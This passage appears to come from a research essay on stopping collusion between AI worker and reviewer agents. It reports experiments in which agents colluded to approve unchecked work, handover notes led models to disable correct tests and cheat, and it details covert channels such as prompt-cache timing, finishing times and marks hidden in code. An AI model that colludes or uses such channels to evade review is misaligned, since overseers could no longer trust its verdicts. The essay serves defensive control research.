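An operator could wipe the agents again before they reach that point. In the saved histories, collusion took an average of about six episodes to form in GPT-6-Luna, three in DeepSeek and nearly seven in Gemini. But a freshly wiped agent in this game rejects nearly all work, good or bad, because the log never arrives. Frequent wipes would therefore keep both reviewers obedient, but they would approve almost nothing.

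Partial wipes were less reliable. Cahyono deleted the past chat, the private reflections or the reasons for verdicts, one at a time, from both agents' memories. Some collusion continued in 8 of the 9 combinations of model and deleted part, all except GPT-6-Luna without its past chat. DeepSeek's collusion rate barely changed, whichever part was deleted. For Gemini, the effect depended on how the collusion had begun. Deleting the chat cut the rate to 22% in pairs where one agent had relaxed the rule privately, but left it at 96% in pairs with an open agreement. The agreement had probably been repeated in other parts of the memory.

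Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, explains why such copies are hard to avoid. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they live in Paris and later deletes that message. The chatbot's answers may still reveal the city, because the model wrote them with the message in its context. Ohrimenko therefore counts a message m′ as dependent on m if m was in the context when the model wrote m′, or if m′ depends on m through a chain of such messages. A proper deletion removes m and everything that depends on it.

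By this standard, the colluders can keep little of their memory. The agents see their whole history in every episode, so everything they write after the first acceptance depends on that acceptance. Strict deletion would return them to the point just before it, and they would probably collude again if the reward were still in place. Ohrimenko proposes a less drastic design. The harness gives the model only the most relevant earlier messages and keeps a graph of which messages went into which answers. It can then delete a message and everything derived from it, and keep the rest. Ohrimenko built it to protect users' private information, and it would need testing on collusion.

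Limiting memory to the latest episodes is simpler. Ohrimenko shows that a fact can outlast such a limit if recent messages keep repeating it, but collusion did not outlast it in a small pilot by Cahyono. GPT-6-Luna agents that could see only their last two episodes stopped colluding as soon as the reward stopped. With five episodes in view, they colluded in 6 of the first 25 episodes and in none of the next 25. With their full history, they colluded in 72% of episodes throughout. Remembering the reward seems to have sustained the collusion, since remembering later, unrewarded collusion didn't keep it going. The pilot used five histories of one model, and DeepSeek might well behave differently.

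An operator must also make sure that a wipe removes the text. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, a 2026 benchmark of memory deletion, found that asking an agent to forget changes nothing in most agent memory systems. One common design stores the request as another memory. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), a deleted item can survive in raw logs, summaries, search indexes, lessons the agent has drawn from it, and shared stores. In Cahyono's simulated auction, sellers whose memory and chat had been wiped read the public record of trades and kept asking the same price. Even a complete wipe does not change the model's weights.

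### Repairing the channel

In the last experiment, Cahyono removed the cause of the conflict. The agents learned that the character limit no longer applied, so complete logs could get through. Cahyono then planted faults in Bob's work for three episodes. Colluding GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek agents each accepted none of 45 faulty pieces, and Gemini agents accepted 2 of 45. Agents with wiped memories accepted none. The effect was immediate, and nobody had to identify the colluders or catch a violation first.

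The experiment doesn't show how much of this was due to the repair, because it has no comparison with the same faults under the old limit. In a separate pilot with the limit in place, colluding GPT-6-Luna agents accepted only 2 of 27 wrong pieces of work after their partner admitted the work might be wrong. The results on faulty work also don't show whether the agents would accept good work, since an agent that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. Still, of the remedies Cahyono tried, only the repair made it possible to both follow the rule and earn the reward.

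The same approach applies to OpenAI's package store, where many of the tasks that agents sought help with were probably impossible. Operators can look for such conflicts before anything goes wrong by asking whether an agent could score well while obeying every rule. This is harder outside a game. Cahyono knew exactly what to repair, having built the cause into the experiment.

The impossible rule also limits how far the other results generalize. Accepting a summary is a sensible adaptation when the rule leaves no honest way to earn the reward, and agents may find that habit harder to give up than a plan to sneak in bad code. The sample is also small, with fifteen histories per model, all from pairs that had colluded within ten rewarded episodes. Pairs that take longer to start colluding may stop more easily. The three models are also lighter than the strongest now available.

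The main experiments used only code-checking tasks. Cahyono also tested database searches, using five GPT-6-Luna histories. As on the code tasks, the agents still colluded when the reward ended without notice, in 12 of 25 episodes, and stopped after a full wipe. But when Cahyono told them that the reward had ended, they colluded in only 1 of 25 episodes, compared with 56% on the code tasks. The persistence of collusion can therefore vary by task, even within one model.

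### The useful knowledge that a wipe destroys

Agents keep memories because some tasks depend on earlier ones. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, gave agents tasks that referred to earlier ones, such as inviting "my review panel" to a meeting when an earlier request had named its members. Agents succeeded 97–100% of the time when they still had the earlier task in their conversation, and 3–10% of the time without it. Wiping a reviewer's memory removes the same kind of knowledge, including what the project's terms mean, which tools need unusual settings and which odd-looking code is deliberate.

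Wiping an agent's memory can also remove experience that would hurt its performance. When a tool had changed without notice and its documentation was incomplete, agents with outdated experience succeeded in 23% of tasks, compared with 63% for agents with none. The agents with outdated experience copied their old calls without checking and usually reported success. The effect of a wipe also depends on the model. *REM*, a 2026 study of memory in coding agents, found that stored experience helped moderately capable agents but lowered the strongest agents' results by several points.

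One compromise is to delete the conversation but let the agent leave a short handover note. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) reports that such notes can cause misbehaviour in later sessions. In their first sessions, the agents were right to repair outdated software tests, and they wrote notes on how they did it. A typical note read, "when a test disagrees, update the test". In fresh sessions, they faced different tests, which were correct and had caught broken safeguards. In 82% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5 with such notes altered these tests so that they no longer caught the fault, compared with 1% with the original transcript and 3% with no memory. On a separate benchmark of impossible coding tasks, notes raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%.

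Xu and colleagues found the opposite for tool use, where outdated experience did less damage as a note than in the full conversation. The kind of habit may matter, because a transcript contains exact calls that an agent can copy, while a single case tends to become a general rule in a note. A colluding reviewer could easily use a note to pass on a general rule such as "a summary is enough evidence". Cahyono's agents kept full transcripts, so this possibility remains untested.

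An operator can reduce the risk by writing the handover from sources other than the agents' review conversations, such as the specification, the list of known bugs and current tool documentation. The next reviewer then learns what it needs about the project without learning what earlier reviewers let through.

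## Running instances one after another

*Sequencing* means never letting two instances run at the same time. This makes all contact between them one-way, as when an instance that has finished leaves a handover note for one that has not yet started.

The worker then never gets a reply. In Cahyono's review game, an agent could propose that both sides accept whatever seemed reasonable, and hear back before either gave a verdict. A sequenced worker can still leave such a proposal, but it has to commit to the flawed code without knowing whether the reviewer will go along. The two instances cannot bargain over which flaw to let through, clear up a misunderstanding, or immediately reward and punish each other. They can still reward each other later if they meet again and remember the last time, so sequencing works better when the operator also wipes their memories between meetings.

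Even when instances run one after another, an earlier one can pass information to a later one by writing something the later one can read. This happened with the successive batches of agents that METR studied on OpenAI's message board. How much sequencing limits collusion therefore depends on what each run leaves for later instances to read.

### The confinement problem

Computer scientists have worked on this problem since Lampson (1973) asked, in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, how to run a program so that it cannot pass information to any program except its caller. In Lampson's example, a customer gives confidential data to someone else's service, which may try to leak the data to the service's owner. In code review, the worker corresponds to the service and the reviewer to the owner, except that the operator wants the worker to pass the reviewer the code and only the code.

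Some of the leaks on Lampson's list work only while the owner's program runs alongside the service. The service can create a temporary file that the owner checks for before it is deleted. It can also signal to another program by opening and closing files, which the other program detects by trying to open them, or by slowing down and speeding up the whole computer. Running the programs one after another stops these three leaks, but it doesn't stop a service that stores the data until its owner calls it, writes the data to a permanent file, or encodes it in the amount of the bill. Lampson's first rule is therefore that "a confined program must be memoryless".

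Engineers now divide such leaks into two kinds. In a *storage channel*, such as OpenAI's package store, one program changes something that another later reads. In a *timing channel*, the receiver learns something from how long an operation takes. Timing channels usually require both programs to use the same hardware close together in time, because other work soon overwrites the traces.

Sequencing is therefore more effective against timing channels than storage channels, with exceptions on both sides. Lampson's open-file trick is a storage channel, but it works only while both programs are running. A timing channel can also survive sequencing, because a processor's cache, the small fast memory that holds recently used data, can keep traces of a program for a while after it stops.

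Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, and suggested limiting how much information a channel can carry where closing it is impractical. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) examines the same problem for AI agents, which can look for channels their designers never thought of.

### Three ways to schedule programs

Wei-Ming Hu's *lattice scheduling*, from 1992, reduces leaks by choosing the order in which programs run. Hu and Mason describe the method in *Lattice scheduler method for reducing the impact of covert-channel countermeasures*, a patent filed for Digital Equipment Corporation. Each program has a secrecy class, made up of a level such as "secret" and a set of categories such as "nuclear". Class A *dominates* class B if A's level is at least as high as B's and A's categories include all of B's. A program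 in class A may then read everything a program in class B can, so it learns nothing forbidden from traces the class B program leaves in the cache.

The scheduler runs programs in ascending order of security class and clears the cache only when the next program's class does not dominate the last one's. The ordering was meant to avoid most cache clearing, which slowed the system when done often. For example, if four unclassified and four secret programs run in a repeating cycle, the scheduler clears the cache four times per cycle when the two kinds alternate, but only once when all the unclassified programs go first.

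A program can also signal through the length of its turn, for instance by using all of a 10-millisecond turn for a one and half of it for a zero. The next program reads the signal from its own start time. Making every turn the same length closes this channel, but the processor may have to sit idle when a program finishes early.

Lattice scheduling protects secrets, but preventing collusion requires stricter rules. Besides its code, the worker could leave behind other traces to tell the reviewer which bug to ignore. Secrecy rules would allow this because the reviewer may already read the worker's code. An operator worried about collusion therefore has to clear the state before the reviewer starts as well as after it stops.

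*Time protection* clears or divides the hardware that programs share. Ge, Chothia and colleagues built it into seL4, a small operating system core (*Time Protection*, 2018). At each switch between programs, the system empties the caches and other short-term state inside the processor core. It divides the larger caches between the programs, because emptying them would take too long, and gives each program its own copy of the operating system core. Emptying a cache takes longer when the last program changed more data in it, and this delay could reveal information to the next program, so the system makes every switch take the same amount of time.

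In one test on an Intel processor, a sender used its choice of system calls to send 395 bits per second to a receiver that took turns running with it. Time protection reduced the leak from 0.79 bits per round to 0.0006, which Ge and colleagues count as closed or negligible. One of the processor's caches still leaked about 0.05 bits per round, probably because software cannot fully reset the mechanism that fetches data in advance. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, 2023) also notes that contemporary hardware lacked the mechanisms to remove such channels completely.

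The overhead was modest. A protected switch on the Intel machine took about 30 microseconds, compared with less than one for an unprotected switch and 271 for emptying every cache. Most benchmark programs slowed by less than 2%, though one slowed by 5.5% when it had only half the cache. By contrast, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that closing covert channels would impose an unreasonable performance penalty, according to lecture slides from Purdue University.

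Time protection itself partly depends on sequencing. Programs that run simultaneously compete for the connection to main memory, and each can measure how much the other is using it. Ge and colleagues thought this channel was probably impossible to close on then-current hardware, so for untrusted programs that might deliberately leak data, they assumed that only one security group runs at a time.

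*Core scheduling* in Linux enforces a weaker version of that rule. Many processor cores can run two programs at once, and the programs share much of the core's internal state. According to *Core Scheduling* in the Linux kernel documentation, an administrator gives the same label to programs trusted to run together, and the system lets two programs share a core only if their labels match. If no matching program is waiting, half of the core stays idle. When a machine is lightly loaded, the coordination can slow it more than turning core-sharing off altogether would. Core scheduling doesn't fully protect the operating system's own work, and delays in switching can let two programs with different labels overlap briefly. It also doesn't separate programs on different cores, which may still share a larger cache.

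These methods matter when an agent runs code in a sandbox on a machine it shares with others. An operator that gives each agent its own physical machine doesn't need them there. But the model usually runs on a separate server that answers requests from many instances and has its own caches.

### Caches shared between prompts

Before a model answers a prompt, it computes many intermediate numbers from the text. Many servers keep these numbers in a *prompt cache*. When another request begins with the same text, the server reuses them and answers sooner. A quick answer can therefore reveal that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

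Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They compared response times for random prompts and for prompts with the same opening as one they had just sent from another account. They detected caching at eight providers, and at seven of them unrelated customers shared a cache. At least five providers made changes after learning of the results. Gu and colleagues could check whether a particular text was in the cache, but could not reconstruct unknown prompts word by word in practice.

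A year later, *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. All three providers kept accounts separate when customers contacted them directly. The separation failed when customers went through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, because OpenRouter used its own credentials for all of them and so looked like a single account to the provider. The usage reports showed one customer's text being reused for another in every cross-account test at Groq and in 4.8% of them at OpenAI. The leak disappeared when customers supplied their own credentials. OpenAI's package store had a similar weakness, since many runs there used one credential.

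Separation between accounts doesn't help an operator whose worker and reviewer both run under the company's account. Running the reviewer after the worker isn't enough either, because providers keep cached prompts for about five minutes to 24 hours, according to *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026). A reviewer that starts a minute after the worker stops may still use the same cache.

The remedy is a separate cache for each instance, or at least for each group that may share information. vLLM, a program for running models, stores each block of cached text under a key calculated from that block and everything before it. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes an optional *salt*, an extra value included in the first key that changes every later key too. Requests with different salts cannot reuse each other's cached work, even if their text is identical. The operator can therefore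 separate successive runs by giving each a new salt, without waiting for old entries to expire.

Separate caches make the server repeat work. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) measured a median wait for the first word about 45% longer on a medium-sized model at moderate load, and several times longer on smaller models at higher loads. Much of this delay may be avoidable. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) adds the salt only at the point where prompts start to differ, and estimates that this keeps 93% of the benefit. The worker and reviewer could then share the cached copy of the company's standing instructions. Sun and Xiao point out that others can still tell whether somebody recently used the shared part. This reveals very little if every run begins with the same instructions.

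Yan and Zhang propose keeping one cache for everyone and delaying suspicious answers so that reused work looks new. Their system made three known attacks little better than guessing. Sun and Xiao argue that such delays don't hide enough, because the time saved on one request also lets the requests waiting behind it finish sooner. They measure a leak by the *advantage* ε, which is how often an observer answers "cached" when the text is cached, minus how often it does so when the text isn't. An ε of 0 means there is no leak, and an ε of 1 means the observer is always right. When they disguised only the request that reused cached work, ε stayed at 0.96 or higher.

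They also prove that, in general, if a provider allows a leak of at most ε, a customer's gain from text that k other accounts wrote is at most proportional to kε. With no leak, customers gain nothing from each other's text and only the provider can benefit from the saved work, because any speed-up that an instance can notice is also a possible signal.

These studies concern outsiders who spy on an unwitting customer. Two colluding instances could do better, because the sender can choose what to put in the cache. But an instance doesn't normally see how long its own answers take, so it needs a tool that can send requests and read a clock. Ge and colleagues considered it impractical to hide the time from ordinary programs, except under extreme constraints. A reviewer that has no tools and only reads code and writes a verdict may be one of the few cases where hiding the time is practical.

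### Eight reviews in series

Suppose an operator has eight reviews to run and each takes half an hour. Running them in parallel takes half an hour on eight machines, and running them in series takes four hours on one. The total computing time is four hours either way, so the main drawback of running them in series is the delay.

The operator can also run the reviews in batches. Eight reviewers make 28 pairs, and in each pair, either the two reviews overlap in time or one finishes before the other starts.

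| Reviews at a time | Total time | Pairs that overlap | Pairs in which one could leave notes for the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30 minutes | 28 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 hour | 12 | 16 |
| 2 | 2 hours | 4 | 24 |
| 1 | 4 hours | 0 | 28 |

If the operator clears nothing between runs, running instances one after another only moves pairs from the third column to the fourth. The first reviewer in a full series could leave notes for seven others. Clearing the state between runs removes most of these routes and adds little time. If a new virtual machine takes two minutes to start, the seven changeovers add 14 minutes to the four hours.

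The operator has to do more than remove network connections. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) identifies six ways one agent's actions could affect its own later runs after its context is reset. Removing all the agent's network tools blocked none of them. Blocking all six would have made the agent useless, because it needed them to do its work. An operator can instead let an agent write freely while it works, then discard everything except the finished product.

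### An order that sends nothing back

For one worker and one reviewer, the sequence could look like this:

1. The worker runs in a new virtual machine with its own cache salt, and stops after a fixed half hour.
2. The harness makes a read-only copy of the code and deletes the machine, including the worker's notes, temporary files and credentials.
3. The reviewer starts in another new machine with a different salt. It receives the copy and the customer's description of what the code should do, and can write only to its own machine and a verdict form.
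4. At the end of the next half hour, the harness passes the form to the operator and deletes the reviewer's machine.
5. Only then does the next worker start.

Running instances one after another resembles a proposal in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) to run each task in a fresh context with explicit inputs and outputs. The agents in that study had no deliberate isolation between tasks.

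The fixed half hours stop an instance from signalling through its finishing time. If a reviewer could choose which minute of its half hour to finish in, and a later instance could see that minute, the choice would convey up to log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits, enough to single out one of 30 functions. A fixed release time removes this signal, but the machine may sit idle after a quick review. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, similarly groups outgoing requests into fixed time windows and pads outputs to standard sizes. Its designers expect some leakage to remain, since an agent can still choose between several acceptable wordings.

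The verdict form corresponds to the bill in Lampson's example, which can carry a message because the owner has to receive it. Lampson estimated that restricting the bill's format could limit the message to a few bits or tens of bits. A yes or no on each of eight changes carries eight bits, while a page of comments can carry thousands. The worker never sees the form, because that instance no longer exists. But if the operator gives the form to the next worker, a reviewer can send a message to a later copy of the worker.

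Some feedback of this kind is hard to avoid, because a worker has to know about the bugs to fix them. The operator can start a new worker and give it only the file, the line and a standard category for each fault. Each correction adds half an hour of work and half an hour of review, so a change that needs two corrections takes three hours in all. Messages can also pass from worker to reviewer, because the reviewer has to see the code itself and the worker may have hidden a message in it.

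## Random pairing and rotation

A worker can hide a mark in its code to point out the flaw it wants approved. The mark only works if the reviewer knows what it means and has a reason to go along with it. Two instances that repeatedly check each other's work can develop both the shared meaning and the reason to cooperate. An operator can disrupt this most simply by assigning a new reviewer at random for each piece of work or by rotating reviewers on a schedule.

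### Why repeated meetings help colluders

Economists study the problem with the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Suppose two agents check each other's code and have agreed to overlook each other's flaws. If both keep the agreement, each gets 3 points. If only one reports the other, it gets 5 and its partner gets 0. If both report, each gets 1. Economists call keeping the agreement "cooperation", but here it is the collusion that the operator wants to prevent.

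In a single round, reporting is always the better choice, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. In a longer series, an agent can punish a partner that betrayed it. The *discount factor* δ is the value of a point in the next round compared with a point now, and it can also stand for the probability that there will be a next round. Suppose each agent keeps the agreement until the other breaks it, and from then on reports everything. Keeping the agreement for good is worth

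3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

Breaking it brings 5 points now and 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Keeping the agreement is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 0.5.

Now put the two agents in a pool of 20 and draw each agent's partner from the 19 others in every round. Agents recognise one another, and only the betrayed partner punishes. Betrayal still gains 2 points now (5 instead of 3). It costs 2 points (1 instead of 3) only in rounds where the same two agents meet again, which happens with probability 1/19. Betrayal therefore doesn't pay if

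2 ≤ (1/19) × 2 × δ/(1 − δ)

This requires δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 19, or δ ≥ 0.95.

At both thresholds, an agent that betrays its partner will meet that partner once more on average. A fixed pair can sustain collusion if it expects to play two rounds in total, but a pair in the pool must expect to play 20. For a pool of N agents, the threshold for δ, the probability of another round, is 1 − 1/N, or 0.99 with 100 agents.

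The calculation assumes that agents remember who betrayed them, so wiping their memories after each round removes the threat of retaliation. It also assumes that an agent gains by betraying its partner, so neither threshold applies to two instances with the same aim.

### When the whole pool punishes

Colluders can get around the higher threshold if agents other than the victim also punish. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that a community can sustain cooperation even when its members know only what has happened to them. Each member cooperates until another betrays it, and then betrays everyone it meets. Members don't have to recognise each other, because betrayal spreads through the community and eventually reaches the member that started it.

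In a pool of 20, the average number of betrayers grows from 1 to roughly 2, 4, 7, 12, 17 and 20 over the next six rounds. The first betrayer gets 5 points from each partner that is still cooperating and 1 from each that has started betraying. If fewer than half of its meetings, with later ones counted for less, are with cooperating partners, it averages less than the 3 points it would have earned by cooperating. In this pool, that happens when δ is above about 0.84. Random pairing raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 if only victims punish, but to only 0.84 if everyone does. A larger pool helps only to a limited extent, because the number of betrayers nearly doubles each round at first, so doubling the pool delays the spread by only about one round.

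The threat works only if victims are willing to pass the punishment on. A patient victim may prefer to keep cooperating to slow the spread of defection. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) solved this with milder punishments, for example by letting a public random signal occasionally restart cooperation. Cooperation then also survives small amounts of noise.

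People rarely sustain cooperation when they are paired at random. In *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, Duffy and Ochs (2008) had groups of 14 students play a prisoner's dilemma with a 90% chance of another round. The students could not recognise one another. With these payoffs, contagious punishment could in theory have sustained full cooperation in pools of up to 30. Students in fixed pairs cooperated 55% of the time, but those in random pairs did so only 7.5% of the time, and less as they gained experience. When the experimenters moved a group from fixed to random pairs, its cooperation collapsed immediately.

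Pool size and group size can change this result. *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future* (Camera and Casari, 2009) found high and rising cooperation in anonymous pools of four, where each player meets the same person about every third round. *Group Size and Cooperation among Strangers* (Duffy and Xie, 2016) found that players in a pool of 12 cooperated more when they met in random groups of six than in random pairs. A defection in a group of six affects five others at once, so the punishment spreads faster. An operator who rotates reviewers among a handful of instances, or puts half the pool on every panel, may therefore do little to reduce collusion.

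An operator can also exploit a weakness in contagious punishment. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey, reports that if each member of an anonymous pool has a small, independent chance of being a type that always betrays, cooperation almost disappears in a large enough pool, however patient the others are. Some members are betraying others anyway, so one more betrayer barely changes how the pool behaves, and the threat of punishment deters little. The same happens when members recognise each other but seldom meet the same partner twice. Among AI agents, a few reviewers that report every flaw they find could serve as the members that always betray, though the theorem concerns very large pools and gives no number for a pool of 20.

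Wolitzky explains that gossip can restore cooperation, because a large pool can again punish individual offenders if partners can tell each other how everyone else has behaved. A message board like the one in OpenAI's package store would give agents a place to gossip, so random pairing works best when the agents are also isolated.

### Rotating officials

Governments rotate staff to break up corrupt relationships. U4's *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption* describes how some customs administrations regularly move officials between offices, and in 1998 the German federal government issued a directive on rotating staff in sensitive posts. The effect is hard to measure in practice because nobody knows the true level of corruption before or after rotation. Abbink therefore tested it in a laboratory experiment in *Staff Rotation* (1999, published in a journal in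 2004).

In each of 30 rounds, one participant played a firm and another played an official. The instructions did not mention bribery. The firm could offer the official between 1 and 9 talers, the experiment's currency, and the experimenters tripled any amount the official accepted. Accepting carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose all their earnings and have to stop playing. The official then chose either an honest decision, which gave each player 36 talers, or a corrupt one, which gave the firm 56 and the official 30 but took 3 from each of the 16 other participants. Since the official chose after taking the money, the firm had to trust that it would get something in return.

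Abbink compared 18 fixed pairs from an earlier experiment with 54 new participants who got a new partner at random each round. The average bribe offer was 2.93 talers in the fixed pairs and 1.65 with rotation. Corrupt decisions fell from 43.3% of rounds to 14.3%. Officials were less likely to return the favour after receiving an offer, so the drop in corrupt decisions was not just due to smaller bribes.

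Each firm rotated among only three officials, but the participants didn't know this and couldn't recognise one another, so they met the same people more often than they realised. Rotation reduced corruption because they believed they were dealing with strangers. AI agents that can identify a former partner from its name or writing style would not believe this, so rotation would be less effective.

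Later experiments confirmed the effect on officials but found mixed results for firms. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that officials in both countries returned favours less often when paired with strangers. German firms anticipated this and offered fewer and smaller bribes. In *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020), officials had committed to returning the favour if they took a bribe. Rotation did not change how many firms offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer corrupt decisions.

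Even with rotation, one decision in seven in Abbink's experiment was corrupt. Some people returned a favour to a stranger who could do nothing for them later, and language models trained on human writing might do the same. Abbink also left out the drawbacks of rotation, such as having to train staff for new posts and losing their knowledge of current cases. Operators face similar problems when reviewers are new to a project.

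### Habits that spread through random pairs

In all of these experiments, at least one player could gain by letting the other down. When both players gain by doing the same thing, they don't need threats to cooperate, and changing partners can spread a habit through the whole pool.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, drew pairs at random from groups of 24 language-model agents. Each agent in a pair picked one of ten letters, and both gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent saw only its own last five encounters and wasn't told that it belonged to a group. Groups of all four models tested settled on a single letter, within 15 rounds of the whole group for three of the models. Groups of 200 agents reached agreement at a similar speed. A larger pool makes it harder for a victim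 to punish a betrayer, but in this experiment it hardly slowed the spread of a convention.

Testing agents one at a time would not have predicted the winning letter. In a version with two letters, M and Q, agents with no history chose each equally often. But after playing M and then Q in two failed encounters, an agent chose M 85% of the time. After the same history with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Asymmetries like this one pushed whole groups towards the same letter. An operator could therefore check each reviewer separately, find no bias, and still end up with a biased pool.

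Ashery and colleagues found that a few agents that always played the other letter could make the rest of the group abandon an established convention. The number required depended on the model and the letter. Both honest reviewers and colluders could change a pool's habits this way.

The outcome also depends on who can meet whom and how much each agent remembers. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran a similar game with 16 agents, each linked to only three others. Some networks were mixed, meaning that short chains of links connected any two agents. Others were clustered, meaning that an agent's partners were often partners of each other, or that only a few links joined groups. The table shows how often partners' choices matched at the end and how many pairwise encounters it took before the number of letters in use stopped changing much.

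| Encounters remembered | Mixed: choices that matched | Mixed: encounters to settle | Clustered: choices that matched | Clustered: encounters to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 419 | 94.2% | 926 |
| 10 | 85.2% | 615 | 89.1% | 190 |

Clustered networks usually kept more letters in use, because different neighbourhoods settled on different ones. With long memories, these networks settled quickly. If an operator rotates reviewers only within small teams, a bad habit may stay in one team but take hold there sooner. Rotating reviewers through the whole pool exposes everyone to the habit.

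Short memories were not a safeguard in the mixed networks, where agents that remembered two encounters came closest to complete agreement. In Cahyono's review game, agents that could see only their last two episodes stopped colluding once the reward ended. The games differ, though, because agents in the networks were always rewarded for matching letters. Remembering nothing can be safer than remembering a little, depending on the options. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's agents chose almost evenly among the ten letters when they had no history, but when Ashery and colleagues offered the whole alphabet, agents without any memory overwhelmingly picked A, which neither rotation nor wiping memory can prevent.

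Picking a letter breaks no rule, so these experiments can't show how readily a forbidden habit would spread. Cahyono's results suggest one could spread, since agents that had learned to accept summaries kept accepting them with new partners. Both letter experiments also used models that are now old. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert ran theirs on Gemini 2.0 Flash, though Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same choice in 95% of 240 sampled decisions.

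### Capping the chance of any pairing

A purely random draw ignores which reviewer is best suited to the work. Scientific conferences also have to match work to suitable reviewers, with thousands of papers and reviewers who each know only part of the field. They typically score every possible pairing for similarity, based partly on which papers reviewers ask for, and a program finds the assignment with the highest total score. Reviewers can exploit this method. At one computer science conference, investigators found a group of authors and reviewers who had colluded to get assigned to each other's papers.

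Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, put a limit on the probability of each pairing. Let S be the similarity between reviewer r and paper p, F the probability that r reviews p, and Q the highest probability the organisers will allow. The program chooses the probabilities that

maximise the sum of S × F over all pairs, with F ≤ Q for every pair

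It must also give every paper the right number of reviewers and avoid giving any reviewer too many papers. This is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve efficiently. A second step draws an actual assignment at random, so that each pairing occurs with its chosen probability.

The limit holds no matter how a reviewer manipulates the scores. If the limit, Q, is 50%, a reviewer who has promised an author a good review will get the paper at most half the time. On data from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, a 50% limit kept 90.8% of the highest possible total similarity. The organisers can set a lower limit for pairings they distrust, such as a reviewer and a former co-author.

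Two dishonest reviewers on one paper are more dangerous than one, because together they can outvote a third. Jecmen and colleagues therefore also considered limiting the probability that two particular reviewers get the same paper. Finding the best assignment under arbitrary limits of this kind is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. The problem becomes manageable if the organisers sort reviewers into groups, for example by university, and allow at most one from each group on a paper. In the tests, adding this rule didn't noticeably reduce the total similarity.

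An operator of AI agents could use the same method, grouping instances that have worked on the same project or could write to the same store. The match between reviewers and work may suffer less than at a conference. Reviewers that are copies of one model with the same tools and documents are equally suited to every piece of code, so the operator can draw among them evenly without worsening the match. The limit matters more if some reviewers have access or project knowledge that others lack. In either case, the operator should draw the reviewer after the worker has finished, so that the worker can't tailor its code to a reviewer it knows.

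### A random panel of three

Suppose that 20 of the 100 instances in a pool would collude with a worker, and a change goes through if two of three reviewers approve it. If the colluders could choose the panel, they would always win. With a random panel, they win only if it includes at least two of them. There are 161,700 ways to choose three instances from 100. Of these panels, 15,200 contain exactly two colluders (190 pairs of colluders times 80 others), and 1,140 contain three. The probability of a colluding majority is therefore

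(15,200 + 1,140) / 161,700 ≈ 10.1%

The approval rule matters as much as the draw. If all three reviewers must approve, the colluders' chance falls to 0.7%. If one approval is enough, their chance rises to 49%. It also depends heavily on how common colluders are.

| Colluders among 100 instances | Chance of a colluding majority on a panel of three |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6% |
| 20 | 10.1% |
| 40 | 35.1% |
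| 50 | 50% |
| 100 | 100% |

A worker that can resubmit a rejected change gets another randomly drawn panel. With a 10.1% chance of a colluding majority on each attempt, the worker is more likely than not to get one within seven attempts. The operator can prevent this by sending a resubmitted change back to the same panel.

The calculation assumes that exactly 20 of the 100 instances collude. If all 100 share weights and the disposition to collude lies in those weights, the number of colluders is either 0 or 100. Random assignment then doesn't help, because all possible panels behave the same way. If an operator thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has this disposition, the expected number of colluders is still 20, but the chance of a colluding majority is 20% instead of 10.1%, and drawing a new panel doesn't reduce it.

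Actual pools can fall between these extremes because copies with the same weights may behave differently in different circumstances. For example, only a small fraction of OpenAI's agents joined the main message board, and agents with hard tasks and long budgets were more likely to join. Random assignment protects against collusion that depends on such circumstances, or on a note from an earlier partner, as long as only a small part of the pool is affected.

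## How many copies run and which models are mixed

Besides assigning instances at random, the operator decides how many copies are in the pool and whether they all run the same model. Tan and colleagues studied both choices in *More than Independent*, using a small imitation of the wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board.

### A quiz with half the answers missing

Between 2 and 128 copies of a model take the same four-question quiz at the same time, with one question per round. Each question is about the share of workers in a particular US state who have construction jobs. Each copy's private notes contain two of the four answers, so in every round half the copies have the answer. The answers are random numbers, so a copy that lacks one can only guess it or read it somewhere.

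The copies share a wiki that has no search, page list or record of recent changes, so a copy can open a page only by typing its exact title. In each round, every copy may add text to one page and then read one page before answering. The instructions say that anyone taking the quiz can edit the wiki, and they forbid participants to share answers or use each other's. They don't suggest page titles or mention that the other participants are copies.

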